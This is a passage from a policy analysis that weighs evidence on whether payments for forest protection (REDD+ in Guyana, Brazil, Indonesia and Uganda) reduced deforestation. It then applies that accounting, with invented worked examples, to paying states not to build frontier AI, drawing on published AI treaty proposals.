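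Sponsors will also pay in their money over several years. Norway would pay out its loan gradually until 2035, and Germany plans to spread €1 billion over nine annual payments, starting with €126.6 million in 2027 (Plans for the Planet's *TFFF to receive €127 million from Germany in 2027*). Even if the facility reaches its target, it will have much less than $10 billion to invest at first.

The Brazilian government expects the first payments in 2028 and has said they may be smaller than planned, according to Mongabay's *Brazil's forest fund faces a slow takeoff at COP30 despite initial support* (2025). A $50 billion fund with the same profit margin as the full plan would have $1.6 billion a year for forests. At current deforestation rates, that would pay about $2.40 a hectare and reduce the lower fine from $400 to about $240.

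## Did the payments reduce deforestation?

By 2018 Norway had paid Brazil $1.2 billion, and clearing in the Amazon was about a quarter of its 2004 level. This does not show that the payments caused the fall. Beef prices, rainfall, policing and elections also change from year to year, and any of them can push a country's deforestation above or below its reference level. Researchers evaluating a single project can compare it with similar forest nearby that receives no payments, but for a whole country they have to construct the comparison.

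### Building a comparison country

The usual method is synthetic control. Researchers take several countries without an agreement and give each a weight between 0 and 1, with the weights adding up to 1. They choose weights that make the combined clearing match the paid country's clearing in the years before the agreement. For each later year,

effect = weighted average of clearing in the unpaid countries − clearing in the paid country

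In this invented example, country A has a weight of 0.75 and country B a weight of 0.25. The agreement begins in year 4.

| Thousand hectares cleared | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Country B | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 | 24 |
| Weighted average | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Paid country | 5 | 6 | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| Estimated effect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |

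The paid country cleared an average of 6,000 hectares a year both before and after the agreement, so a historical reference level would show no reduction. The comparison shows a reduction of 5,000 hectares because clearing would otherwise have kept rising.

The estimate is wrong if something else changed in the paid country at the same time, such as its government. Leakage also distorts it. If 1,000 hectares of clearing move from the paid country to country B, the estimated reduction is 1,250 hectares, even though total clearing has not changed.

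Researchers judge whether a gap could be due to chance by repeating the calculation for each unpaid country as if it had signed an agreement. If the paid country has the largest gap among ten countries, the probability of that happening by chance is one in ten. Few countries resemble Guyana, so this test can't be very strong there.

### Guyana during and after the payments

Roopsind, Sohngen and Brandt (2019), in *Evidence That a National REDD+ Program Reduces Tree Cover Loss*, applied the method to Norway's agreement with Guyana, using University of Maryland satellite data for 2000 to 2017. According to Mongabay, they compared Guyana with countries including Suriname and Gabon, which also have a lot of forest and little clearing, and accounted for mining profits, farming and population.

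Guyana's REDD+ agreement is estimated to have reduced tree cover loss by 35 per cent between 2010 and 2015, avoiding 12.8 million tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions. Gold prices had soared, and the analysis suggested that Guyana would have lost much more forest to miners without the agreement.

The estimate suggests that Norway's agreement reduced deforestation, but by less than its payment formula implied. The formula credited Guyana with 13.3 million tonnes of avoided emissions for 2012 alone, more than the estimated total of 12.8 million. Guyana had earned $190 million by May 2015, or about $15 for each tonne in that estimate, three times the official price.

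After the payments ended in 2015, tree cover loss more than doubled, and in 2016 it rose above the comparison country's. Roopsind suspected that the end of the payments contributed but could not say exactly why losses had risen. In a press release from Boise State, where he worked, the researchers concluded that payments protect forests only if the payments continue.

Pradeepa Bholanath of the Guyana Forestry Commission accepted the result for the payment years but denied that clearing had risen afterwards. Her team used sharper images and tried to separate clearing from natural tree death, which are counted together in the Maryland data. Its estimates of the deforestation rate were 0.048 per cent for 2017 and 0.051 per cent for 2018, both below the threshold above which Norway had cut its payments. Norway's environment ministry added that drought from a powerful El Niño, a periodic warming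 of the Pacific, had probably killed many trees in 2016.

Roopsind stood by his numbers. The El Niño explanation is plausible, because a comparison that includes Gabon would understate the effect of a South American drought. It also fits the Maryland data, in which losses were back at their earlier level in 2018 although the payments had not resumed. But the official figures cannot rule out a brief jump. According to the *Guyana MRVS Report and Accuracy Assessment Year 2018*, the commission measured 2015 and 2016 as a single 24-month period, so the two-year average would have hidden a jump in 2016.

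Tim Laing, an economist who has studied the agreement, praised the method but doubted that it accounted for the causes of clearing. Modern techniques let miners extract more gold from less land, for example, so mining profits may be a poor guide to forest loss. He also noted that little of the money was spent in Guyana while the agreement ran. Even by January 2024, Guyana's REDD+ fund had disbursed only about $70 million of the $150 million it had received, according to Mongabay's *In the Guyana Shield the fight against deforestation is not ambitious enough* (2025).

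The payments therefore cannot have worked mainly by compensating miners or villagers. They could have worked by giving officials a reason to keep deforestation below Norway's ceiling, but it is hard to find policies that officials used to do this. Janette Bulkan, a forestry researcher, said in Mongabay's *Guyana deforestation rate hits 7 year low officials say* (2018) that neither the mining nor the forestry agency had made any changes to reduce deforestation.

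Roopsind also had no satisfactory way to measure leakage into Suriname. Because Suriname was one of the comparison countries, any clearing that moved there would have made the agreement look more effective than it was.

### Brazil's two falls

INPE's annual figures for the Brazilian Amazon run from 1988. The last two in the table are first estimates.

| Year to July | Square kilometres cleared | Events |
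|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 27,772 | Brazil adopts its action plan |
| 2008 | 12,911 | Last year before the Amazon Fund |
| 2009 | 7,464 | Norway makes its first donation in October |
| 2012 | 4,571 | Lowest figure until 2026 |
| 2018 | 7,536 | Last full year before Bolsonaro |
| 2019 | 10,129 | Donors suspend payments in August |
| 2021 | 13,038 | Fund approves no new projects |
| 2025 | 5,796 | Third year of Lula's new term |
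| 2026 | 3,335 | Lowest figure since 1988 |

Almost nine tenths of the fall in deforestation between 2004 and 2012 happened before Norway's first donation. Dias describes the fund as a result of that fall, rather than a cause as in the usual account, because falling deforestation gave Brazil influence in the climate talks.

Deforestation fell by 42 per cent in the year after Norway made its offer. That year also brought a global financial crisis, lower farm prices and new restrictions on credit for Amazon farmers, all of which may have contributed to the drop.

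Assunção, Gandour and Rocha (2015), in *Deforestation slowdown in the Brazilian Amazon*, tried to separate the effects of farm prices and policy by comparing municipalities between 2002 and 2009. They found that clearing responded to prices. After allowing for this, they estimated that from 2005 to 2009, mostly before the fund existed, Brazil's conservation policies prevented about 73,000 square kilometres of clearing, or 56 per cent of what would otherwise have occurred.

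The loss of donor money also does not easily explain the rise in deforestation under Bolsonaro, because clearing increased by a third in the year to July 2019, before the donors suspended their payments. His government also stopped imposing sanctions on land where satellites had detected illegal clearing. These sanctions are widely seen as the most effective tool against deforestation, according to ABC News' *Brazil says Amazon deforestation fell to the lowest level since 1988* (2026). Lula restored them in 2023 along with the rest of the action plan.

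Credit rules also tightened. Between February 2023 and April 2026, BNDES, the bank that runs the Amazon Fund, refused 1.1 billion reais in loans to owners of land with alerts for illegal clearing, according to Jornal de Brasília's *BNDES veta R$ 1,1 bi em crédito para donos de terras* (2026). Weak demand for farm goods is unlikely to explain the recent fall in deforestation, since Brazilian agriculture was setting production and export records at the same time.

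Clearing in the Cerrado savanna also fell to its lowest level since measurements began in 2001 (Ritchie 2026, *Deforestation in the Brazilian Amazon falls to its lowest year on record*). This counts against the idea that farmers simply moved from the Amazon to the Cerrado. The Amazon Fund's formula rewards Brazil only for clearing less of the Amazon, so the decline in the Cerrado also suggests a nationwide cause.

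BNDES credits the Amazon Fund with helping to cut deforestation drastically and cites the fourfold rise in project approvals, according to Hessel's *Temores com o futuro do Fundo Amazônia a partir do próximo ano* (2026). But the fund's average annual spending fell after inflation. It paid out an average of 224 million reais a year from 2023 to 2025, compared with 206 million from 2010 to 2018, according to Crítica's *Fundo Amazônia quadruplica ritmo anual de aprovações desde 2023* (2026).

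The federal government's own spending grew much faster. Adjusted for inflation, its 2026 budget for fighting deforestation and fires was 133 per cent higher than under Bolsonaro, according to Crítica's *Governo alcança volume histórico des recursos para combater desmatamento e queimadas* (2026). One emergency addition of 337.5 million reais exceeded the fund's average annual spending. The government added this money to comply with Supreme Court orders rather than a foreign agreement, and it arrived in June, too late to explain much of that year's fall in deforestation.

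Individual projects may still have worked. The fund financed payments and technical help for small farmers along the Transamazon highway. In *Effectiveness of a REDD+ Project in the Brazilian Amazon*, Simonet, Subervie and colleagues (2019) estimated that clearing on participating farms fell by about half. Those farms are a tiny part of the region, and their results are weak evidence of how well the fund's other grants worked.

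The record low also counts only complete clearing. Fire, logging and drought have degraded about 40 per cent of the Amazon, and this damage has outpaced clear-cutting in recent years. ABC News' *Environmentalists celebrate Lula's reelection in Brazil* (2026) reported his victory in October, so Brazil will not have a president hostile to the restored policies for now.

### Indonesia's moratorium

In Indonesia, researchers have evaluated the moratorium on new forest concessions that the government promised Norway in 2010 and introduced in 2011. Groom, Palmer and Sileci (2022), in *Carbon emissions reductions from Indonesia's moratorium on forest concessions are cost-effective*, divided the country's forest into squares of 144 hectares. They matched squares inside the moratorium with squares outside it that were similar in features such as elevation and distance from roads and cities.

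They then measured how much more forest cover had changed inside than outside after 2011, and subtracted the slight difference in trend that already existed between the two groups. They preferred this corrected estimate, which gives the lower end of each range below.

By 2018 the moratorium had saved between 117,000 and 150,000 hectares of forest on dry land, which avoided 68 to 87 million tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions. It had no detectable effect on peatland, whose drained soils release large amounts of carbon. There was no sign that clearing had moved just across the moratorium's boundaries.

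These are small gains for a policy that covered 69 million hectares. District officials could remove land from the moratorium and then license it to companies, and they had no agreed share of Norway's money. Forest cover kept declining inside and outside the moratorium's boundaries.

Norway still got good value by this estimate. At $5 a tonne, the reductions up to 2018 were worth $339 million to $435 million, while Norway had agreed to pay only $56 million for a single year. But about $32 million of that payment was for avoided peat fires and decomposition, on which the moratorium had no detectable effect. The official figure of 11.2 million tonnes is close to the researchers' annual average of 10.4 to 13 million, but the match is partly luck. The official method compared one year with a historical average, so a wet year or a fall in palm oil prices could have produced the same result.

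The study measures the effect of the moratorium, not of Norway's offer. The timing suggests that the offer helped bring about the moratorium. However, Indonesia made it permanent in 2019, before Norway had paid anything for results, and forest data can't show whether the government would have adopted a similar ban without the offer.

### Paying the people who own the trees

Randomised trials avoid many of these difficulties, but they are possible only when there are enough recipients to divide at random. For *Cash for carbon* (2017), Jayachandran and colleagues randomly chose 60 of 121 Ugandan villages and offered forest owners there 70,000 shillings (about $28) per hectare each year for two years if they kept their trees.

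Tree cover fell by 4.2 per cent in the villages that received the offer and by 9.1 per cent in the others. Only about a third of eligible owners enrolled, so the effect on those who did was probably larger than this difference. The researchers found no evidence that participants cleared nearby land instead. They valued the delay in emissions at 2.4 times the programme's cost.

Random selection makes it unlikely that prices, rainfall or some hidden difference between villages explains the gap. But the Ugandans who received the money were the same people who decided whether to cut the trees, whereas in Guyana the government received the money and miners did most of the clearing.

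The broadest summary from 2024 is *Modest forest and welfare gains from initiatives for reduced emissions from deforestation*, by Wunder, Schulz and colleagues. They reviewed 32 studies of projects, public payment programmes and a few agreements with governments. To combine results in different units, they expressed each effect as a fraction of the normal variation between sites. The average effect on forests was 0.08 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.04 to 0.11). Researchers conventionally call 0.2 a small effect on this scale.

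A large percentage reduction in deforestation can still save little forest. *A global evaluation of the effectiveness of voluntary REDD+ projects* estimates that 40 projects in nine countries cut deforestation by 47 per cent in their first five years. In a forest that was losing 0.5 per cent of its area a year, a cut of that size saves roughly one hectare in 425 each year. This also explains how projects can slow clearing and still sell far more credits than they have earned.

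Wunder and colleagues found larger effects where the threat of clearing was high and where programmes deliberately chose carbon-rich or threatened forest. All the programmes that chose forest this way were in Latin America, so something else about the region might explain their success. The reviewers also blamed scarce funding and poorly enforced conditions for the modest average effect. Participants became slightly better off materially, with an average effect of 0.09, but did not report greater wellbeing.

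Only three of the studies, from Uganda, Colombia and Brazil, tracked deforestation after payments stopped. Clearing generally returned to about its old rate, but people did not rush to clear the forest they had spared, so the earlier gains remained.

The review had only three results at the government level, for Guyana, Indonesia and the Brazilian state of Amazonas. All three effects were positive, but those in Indonesia and Amazonas were very small. The review also found no statistically significant difference between REDD+ and other conservation measures, so there is no strong evidence that paying for results protects more forest than older methods do.

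### Money or politics

Payments to governments may reduce deforestation by influencing politics and institutions, even when they are too small to match the income from mining or ranching. An agreement can give an environment minister an argument in cabinet, pay for satellite monitoring or make it embarrassing to abandon a weak policy. CIFOR, an international forestry research centre, credits Norway's agreement with raising the political profile of climate change in Guyana. Indonesia introduced its moratorium long before it received any money for results. In Brazil, the Amazon Fund helped pay for inspections when the environment agency's budget shrank.

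Clearing should have risen when the payments stopped if Guyana had held back only to earn Norway's money, but stayed low if the agreement had strengthened its institutions. The Maryland data for 2016 and 2017 favour the first explanation, while the official data favour the second. Both datasets show low losses in 2018, which slightly supports the institutional explanation, although gold was also much cheaper than at its 2012 peak and this may have reduced clearing.

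Such institutions can also be fragile. The Amazon Fund had ample money when Bolsonaro disabled it in 2019.

The table ranks the main claims from the best supported to the least.

| Claim | Who was paid | Support | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct payments slow clearing while they last | Individuals | Strong: a randomised trial and several matched comparisons | The trial lasted only two years |
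| Brazil's own policies caused much of the fall after 2004 | Nobody, for most of the period | Strong: timing and comparisons between municipalities | The exact share depends on the model |
| REDD+ initiatives slow clearing slightly on average | Mostly individuals and projects | Fairly strong: 32 studies | Results vary widely |
| Indonesia's moratorium saved some dryland forest | A state, but only later | Moderate: one detailed study | Norway's part in the policy is uncertain |
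| Norway's agreement reduced forest loss in Guyana | A state | Moderate to weak: one synthetic control study | Few comparison countries and no clear mechanism |
| Payments help through politics and institutions | States | Weak: case histories | Willing governments may have acted anyway |
| The Amazon Fund caused much of Brazil's fall since 2022 | A state | Very weak: approvals rose as clearing fell | Spending hardly changed while enforcement returned |

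## Paying states not to build frontier AI: baselines and eligibility

Norway could compare Guyana's deforestation with decades of satellite images. A payer that asked a state not to build frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the time, would have much less evidence of what the state would otherwise have built. Most states have never trained such a system, so the payer could rely only on their plans and announcements.

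No published proposal appears to apply REDD+ accounting to AI. Researchers have suggested sharing money, technology or access with states that accept limits on AI, but they have not suggested how to calculate what each state has given up. The payment rules tested below are therefore based on an analogy with the forest evidence, and the two states in the example are invented.

### What the existing proposals offer

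*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), written for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute, reviews ways to share the benefits of AI between countries. Leading AI states and companies could share the inputs for building AI, such as data and computing power (compute). They could also share access to finished systems or part of the profits. Some supporters of sharing want to help more countries build their own AI, which is the opposite of paying them not to.

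One idea in the review comes close to payment for forgone activity. Leading states would promise other states a share of their AI profits and useful technology to keep them from pursuing risky development. A state that believed the promise might gain more by cutting its AI investment and taking its share than by entering a race it would probably lose.

The main difficulty is making the promise of payment credible. Indonesia still had its forest while it waited for Norway's money, but a state that had given up its AI programme would fall further behind each year. Dennis and colleagues warn that such a state could end up more dependent than before if the leading states broke their word. The form of the benefit also matters, because in some models of AI competition, sharing technology narrows the gap and could tempt a lagging state into the race. Cash gives the recipient more flexibility, but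 a government can spend it on chips.

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. States that met international safeguards could import the most advanced AI chips, and other states could not. Chips go out of date so fast that no state could stockpile enough to ignore the agreement for long. But Belfield's aim is to make frontier AI development safer and better supervised. Chips would be an odd reward for not building frontier AI, because a compliant state could accumulate a great deal of compute.

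*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, by Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues at Oxford (2025), is aimed mainly at developing countries. It combines a share of the economic gains, help with technology and training, and measures to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading. *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) describes mechanisms from a related workshop, including shared datasets, open models and patent pools. None of them depends on how much AI a country refrains from building.

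*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) calls for much more restraint. It proposes that the United States and China lead a worldwide halt to large-scale AI training and encourage other states to join by offering them security and AI infrastructure for permitted uses. States that refused could face sanctions. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes other treaty proposals that would restrict trade in AI products with states that lack certification.

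The closest proposal drawn from climate policy is modeled on carbon markets rather than forests. In *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, Christoph proposes a cap on the compute used for high-stakes training, with tradable permits for developers. Governments could spend the revenue from permit auctions on auditing and infrastructure in emerging economies. Those economies would receive money because others were building AI, whether or not they had planned to build any themselves.

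### Four rules for an invented pair of states

A payer could count the chips that a state uses to train large AI models. Scher and colleagues put the 2025 price of 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, at about $500,000, or roughly $31,000 each.

Suppose State A has 20,000 such chips, twice as many as a year ago, and State B has had 1,000 for years. Both agree to add no more. Under the first three rules, the payer gives them $1,000 a year for each chip below a reference level. Because the example is invented, we know that without the agreement A would have had 60,000 chips in the third year and B would still have had 1,000. The agreement therefore stops A from adding 40,000 chips and changes nothing in B. A payer that knew this would owe A $40 million for that year and B nothing.

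| Rule | Reference level for A | Payment to A | Reference level for B | Payment to B | Cost per chip prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past growth | 160,000 | $140 million | 1,000 | 0 | $3,500 |
| Projected growth | 300,000 | $280 million | 50,000 | $49 million | $8,200 |
| Blend | 180,000 | $160 million | 100,500 | $99.5 million | $6,500 |
| Flat payment | None | $50 million | None | $50 million | $2,500 |

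Under the past-growth rule, the payer assumes that A would have kept doubling its chips every year. If the payer assumed growth of 50 per cent instead, A's reference level would be 67,500 and its payment $47.5 million, about a third as much. Growth compounds, so after ten years of doubling the reference level would exceed 20 million chips. A historical average like the Amazon Fund's would avoid this compounding, but in a growing industry the average is lower than the current number of chips. A had 10,000 chips last year and 20,000 this year, so its two-year average is 15,000, and it would earn nothing for stopping at 20,000.

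The payer relies on each government's own plans to project growth. State A has announced 300,000 chips and State B 50,000, and neither announcement cost anything. The payer could insist on firmer evidence, such as chip orders, electricity contracts and construction, but governments hoping for payment would then have a reason to sign those contracts.

The payer cannot dismiss ambitious plans out of hand. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) cites a frontier data centre built in about four months. A state with enough money and a supplier of chips could therefore go from an empty site to a serious programme within a year, with little warning from its past record.

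Comparing paid states with unpaid ones would not help much, although this type of comparison worked best for forest projects. Very few states are comparable, and if all of them joined the agreement, no unpaid states would be left for comparison.

The blended rule, like Guyana's, sets the reference level at the midpoint between a state's own past trend and the average for states that train large models, which is 200,000 chips in this example. That average is 200 times B's own number of chips, whereas the average used for Guyana was about 17 times its own deforestation rate. B therefore earns $99.5 million because of other states' activity. To balance such payments, the leading AI states would have to accept reference levels below their own past trends, and they have shown no sign of wanting to sell reductions.

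Under the flat rule, each state receives $50 million a year for staying below 25,000 chips. The payer no longer needs a reference level, and this is the cheapest rule in the table, but only because $50 million is enough for A, which receives $1,250 a year for each of the 40,000 chips it gives up. If A expects to gain more than that from each chip, after the cost of buying and running it, A will refuse, and the payer will still pay B but get nothing in return.

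A flat limit on compute also becomes less restrictive over time. Finke points out that better algorithms and training data would keep improving AI under such a limit, so a state could comply for years and still train a much more capable system at the end. Paying states only to avoid large training runs would also let them build up the compute to carry out such runs later. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a pause in which nobody advances the frontier but the supply of compute keeps growing. In that model, the time a secret programme would need to catch up falls from 12 months to less than six over two years.

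### Who would qualify

The United States controls about 75 per cent of the world's AI compute, China 15 per cent and the European Union 5 per cent, leaving about 5 per cent for everyone else, according to *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*. In January 2025, Dennis and colleagues counted only the United States and China as the main frontier states, with companies in France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates trying to catch up. Most other governments could promise a lot of restraint but have little frontier development to stop, much as Guyana had little deforestation to stop in 2009.

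The level of the limit also affects how many states give anything up. In the treaties that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed, proposed thresholds for regulating training runs range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations. A payment tied to the highest threshold would reward almost every government for carrying on as before. The lowest threshold would affect far more universities and companies, so more states would actually forgo something.

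States that plan to build AI jointly could each claim payment for the same forgone programme. The *Blueprint* argues that mid-sized economies could build competitive frontier models if they pooled their compute and talent, although they probably could not do so alone. If ten states planned a shared cluster of 100,000 chips and each claimed the whole cluster, the payer would be charged for a million chips. To avoid this, the payer would have to assess the group as one seller or divide the cluster among the members before any of them signed.

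The case for paying states with no programme is that they could undermine an agreement by staying out of it. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if the two countries agreed to pause, the next competitor would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. Belfield worries about a "compute haven", a state that attracts AI developers by offering weak rules, much as a tax haven attracts companies. A state could become one without having any AI industry of its own.

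Early membership should also be cheaper and politically easier, because a government without a large AI industry has fewer companies to compensate and faces less lobbying against a limit. Five years later, the same government may have data centres, investors and a ministry that depends on them. Paying only for existing programmes is also arguably unfair, because it rewards the states that raced to build frontier AI. ICT4Peace (2026), a foundation concerned with technology and security, argues that no binding regime on extreme AI risks will win broad support unless it also gives countries access to the technology.

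However, the payer could spend a lot without changing what any state does. If 100 states that would never have built frontier AI each received the $50 million flat payment, the payer would spend $5 billion a year, a quarter more than the Tropical Forest Forever Facility would pay out at full size.

Some states that could build dangerous systems might also hold back without payment. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) uses a game-theory model to show that, under certain conditions, a moratorium on superintelligence is in a state's own interest. Paying such a state would not change its behavior, but the payer would struggle to identify these states, because a government that wants the money has no reason to admit that it would have held back anyway. Offering access to AI models may also have little effect, since Dennis and colleagues note that much of the world can already download models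 close to the frontier for free.

It is probably better to treat the payment as an annual fee, as with Guyana, than as a purchase of avoided AI. A small state could earn a modest fee for duties it carries out, such as admitting inspectors and refusing to host unlicensed training. The payer would know what it was getting even if the state had never intended to build anything. Larger payments would go only to states with substantial programmes, and for those the payer would still have to estimate what they would have built.

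The United States and China have by far the most frontier AI development to stop, but both call AI leadership a national priority, and money may not make up for the strategic power they would give up.

### Building in order to be paid to stop

A government may start building frontier AI if it sees others being paid to stop. Suppose the payer uses the past-growth rule, and State B buys 1,000 more chips just before the agreement begins. This costs about $31 million and doubles its total to 2,000. The payer now assumes that B would have kept doubling its number of chips.

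| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference level for B | 4,000 | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 |
| Actual chips | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Payment | $2 million | $6 million | $14 million | $30 million |

By the end of the fourth year, B has received $52 million and still has the chips. The payer has financed an expansion that would not otherwise have happened.

*Paying the Piper* (Daley and Llavero Pasquina, 2025) describes the same problem in proposals to pay countries for leaving oil and gas in the ground. Basing payment on proven reserves gives governments a reason to explore for more. Owners can also threaten to extract whenever payments are late or prices rise, and their bargaining power grows as the world becomes more determined to keep the fuel underground. Some economists have suggested a reverse auction, in which owners compete to accept the lowest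 payment. That might reduce the price of leaving oil in the ground, but for AI the lowest bids would tend to come from states that were never going to build frontier systems.

Ecuador came closest to trying such a scheme. In 2007 its government offered to leave its largest oil reservoir, under the Yasuní national park, untouched if other countries paid half the revenue it expected to lose. They contributed only a fraction of this, and the initiative collapsed in 2013. Ecuador at least had oil to extract, while a government that has only announced an AI programme gives payers even less reason to believe its threat, unless it starts building.

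A state could also get more money by threatening to build frontier AI than by threatening to clear forest. If one country clears its forest, the trees saved in other countries are still standing. But if a single dangerous AI system could harm everyone, the last state outside an agreement could undo much of the benefit already paid for. That state could then demand far more than its AI programme was worth to it, and states that had joined early for a small fee would regret not holding out.

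A fixed cut-off date would remove the simplest version of this incentive. The payer would calculate every reference level from chips installed before a date that had already passed when it announced the scheme. In the example, B's reference level would stay at 1,000. Its extra chips would put it over that level, so it would earn nothing.

The cutoff date would have to come before serious negotiations, because governments that expect a scheme may start buying early. But a state that began a genuine programme three years after that date could not be paid to stop, even though paying it might prevent more development than all the fees paid to states with no programme.

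The payer would be tempted to make an exception for that state, much as Norway was drawn back to Indonesia, and other governments would notice if it did. A cut-off date is more believable if states that start building after it face a penalty as well as being refused payment. Belfield's agreement offers a possible penalty because the companies that dominate the supply of advanced chips are all in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. If those governments refused to supply any state that started building after the date, a programme begun only to attract payment would be much harder to equip. The refusal would also affect states that wanted the chips for hospitals or weather forecasts, unless suppliers could distinguish those uses from frontier AI.

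## Paying states not to build frontier AI: leakage, permanence and verification

Even after a payer and a state agree on what the state would otherwise have built, AI development may move to another country, restart later or continue in secret. Two proposals for limiting AI are detailed enough to show how this could happen. Neither proposal includes the payment terms, comparisons with forests or worked examples given here.

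### The terms of the two proposals

The 2025 draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is meant to prevent superintelligence, which they define as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. States would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and smaller runs would need no approval. The cap on further training of models that predate the treaty would be lower, at 10²³ operations.

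Within 120 days, each state would place every group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s in a declared facility. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory to the data centre. Governments would also restrict research that improves AI chips or that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train.

The United States and China would run the agreement, each with a veto. The main reward for joining would be continued use of AI chips under supervision. Non-members could not buy AI chips or the machines that make them. If any state pursued superintelligence, members could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or bomb its hardware. The treaty would have no end date. A state that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large groups of chips.

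Finke's 2026 paper is about how such an agreement should end. It assumes the NATO countries and China have signed a limit on training compute, and recommends a term of five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the limit, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If members could not agree on these, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it.

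A member could also leave early, with four months' notice, if extraordinary events justified it. The notice period matches the shortest time needed to build a frontier data centre, so members would have time to respond if an outsider started building one.

### Leakage to states outside the agreement

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Scher and colleagues work, describes several ways in which non-members could weaken the treaty. Companies could move their research to a non-member, and leading researchers could emigrate. Few people can advance the frontier, so a few departures could matter a great deal. Firms outside the treaty would also avoid compliance costs and could undercut firms inside it, which resembles market leakage in forests.

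MIRI's remedies are to ban imports of AI services from non-members and to make it illegal for members' citizens to assist prohibited research anywhere in the world.

Chips should be easier to contain than ranching, because only a few companies make advanced chips and a non-member's existing stock would wear out. But the controls would have to work better than today's. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably already taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China.

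Nobody can contain models that developers have already released for download. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ operations, many of them openly released. Scher and colleagues accept that people will keep using these models, and try only to prevent further large-scale training. A payment could therefore buy restraint only on future models.

Forest accounting would also mismeasure the damage from leakage. Suppose a payer persuades several states to give up a total of a million chips, and 1,000 of them end up in a state outside the agreement. Leakage is 0.1 per cent, which a forest scheme would ignore, but by Scher and colleagues' estimates, 1,000 H100s could exceed the treaty's training limit in 12 days.

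The limit is deliberately below the level they consider dangerous, so breaking it once would not necessarily cause a disaster. But the example shows that the harm from leakage depends on whether the chips are enough to build a dangerous system, not on their share of the total.

### Why one state can undo the restraint of the others

Each country that preserves forest adds to the total benefit, but restraint in AI may not accumulate in the same way. MIRI argues that one reckless project outside an agreement could nullify the sacrifices of all its members.

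Suppose ten states each have a 20 per cent chance of building a dangerous system in the next decade, independently of one another, and that joining an agreement reduces a state's chance to zero. If *n* states stay outside,

chance that at least one builds it = 1 − 0.8^*n*

The table compares this with ten countries that each save 10,000 hectares of forest if they join a forest scheme.

| States that have joined | Forest saved, hectares | Chance that some state builds a dangerous system |
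|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 89% |
| 1 | 10,000 | 87% |
| 5 | 50,000 | 67% |
| 9 | 90,000 | 20% |
| 10 | 100,000 | 0 |

The first forest country to join contributes as much as the last, but in the AI example the first state to join reduces the risk by less than 3 percentage points and the last by 20. If researchers leave the nine member states for the one state still outside and raise its chance of building frontier AI from 20 to 40 per cent, this leakage doubles the remaining risk.

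The example exaggerates the contrast. Real states copy and compete with one another, so their chances are not independent, and an incomplete agreement may still delay a dangerous system. But a payer would still have good reason to make most of the money conditional on enough other states joining, a condition that payments for protecting forests don't need.

### What a year's payment buys

A cleared forest takes decades to regrow, but a paused AI programme can restart with its staff and knowledge intact. How soon it could train a large model depends on the hardware it has kept.

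| What the state has kept | Time before it could finish a large training run |
|---|---|
| A working data centre with 100,000 H100s | About 12 days for a run of 10²⁶ operations |
| Chips, but no data centre | At least four months to build one, plus the run |
| No chips, after the world has dismantled its chip supply chain | Perhaps a decade or more |

The first row is scaled up from Scher and colleagues' training times, the second is based on the construction record that Finke cites, and the third is Scher and colleagues' estimate. They rejected dismantling the supply chain because it would also end the safe use of AI.

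An annual payment therefore buys a year's delay. Delaying forest clearing has some value in itself, but with AI most of the benefit depends on what people do during the year. Scher and colleagues want researchers to use a halt to learn how to make superintelligent systems safe, and they think five years might not be enough. If nobody did that work, the payer would face much the same danger when the delay ended, perhaps from a state with better chips.

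The delay is more secure if the state gives up its chips. Under Scher and colleagues' terms, a state that stopped receiving payments would have to surrender its chips before leaving. Finke's proposal has no such requirement, so a departing state could start a large training run as soon as its four months' notice expired.

### Why a buffer pool would not work

A forest buffer pool works because one tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect as another. A payer could set aside some of the credits it had bought for restraint by nine AI states, but cancelling them would not make a dangerous system in a tenth state any less dangerous.

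The tenth state also could not easily prove that it had destroyed the system. Barnett (2026) explains in *The Closing Window* that training produces many copies of a model on different chips, and that the largest open models take up only about a terabyte. Even a government that had deleted every copy might be unable to convince its rivals. A model that needs 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train can run on just a few, so inspectors would have to watch far smaller sites than before.

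Barnett, who also co-wrote the draft treaty, classes developing or releasing such a model as almost impossible to reverse, and the spread of hardware as difficult to reverse. A deposit could therefore still be useful for smaller breaches. If inspectors found 500 undeclared chips before anyone had trained a dangerous model on them, the state could hand over the chips and forfeit part of its deposit. Once a dangerous model existed, the deposit could compensate other states for some of their costs but could not restore the earlier situation.

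### How a planned end changes the incentives

Finke warns that if developers expect the agreement to lapse, they can spend its last years preparing to expand. Farmers waiting for a forest contract to expire can do the same.

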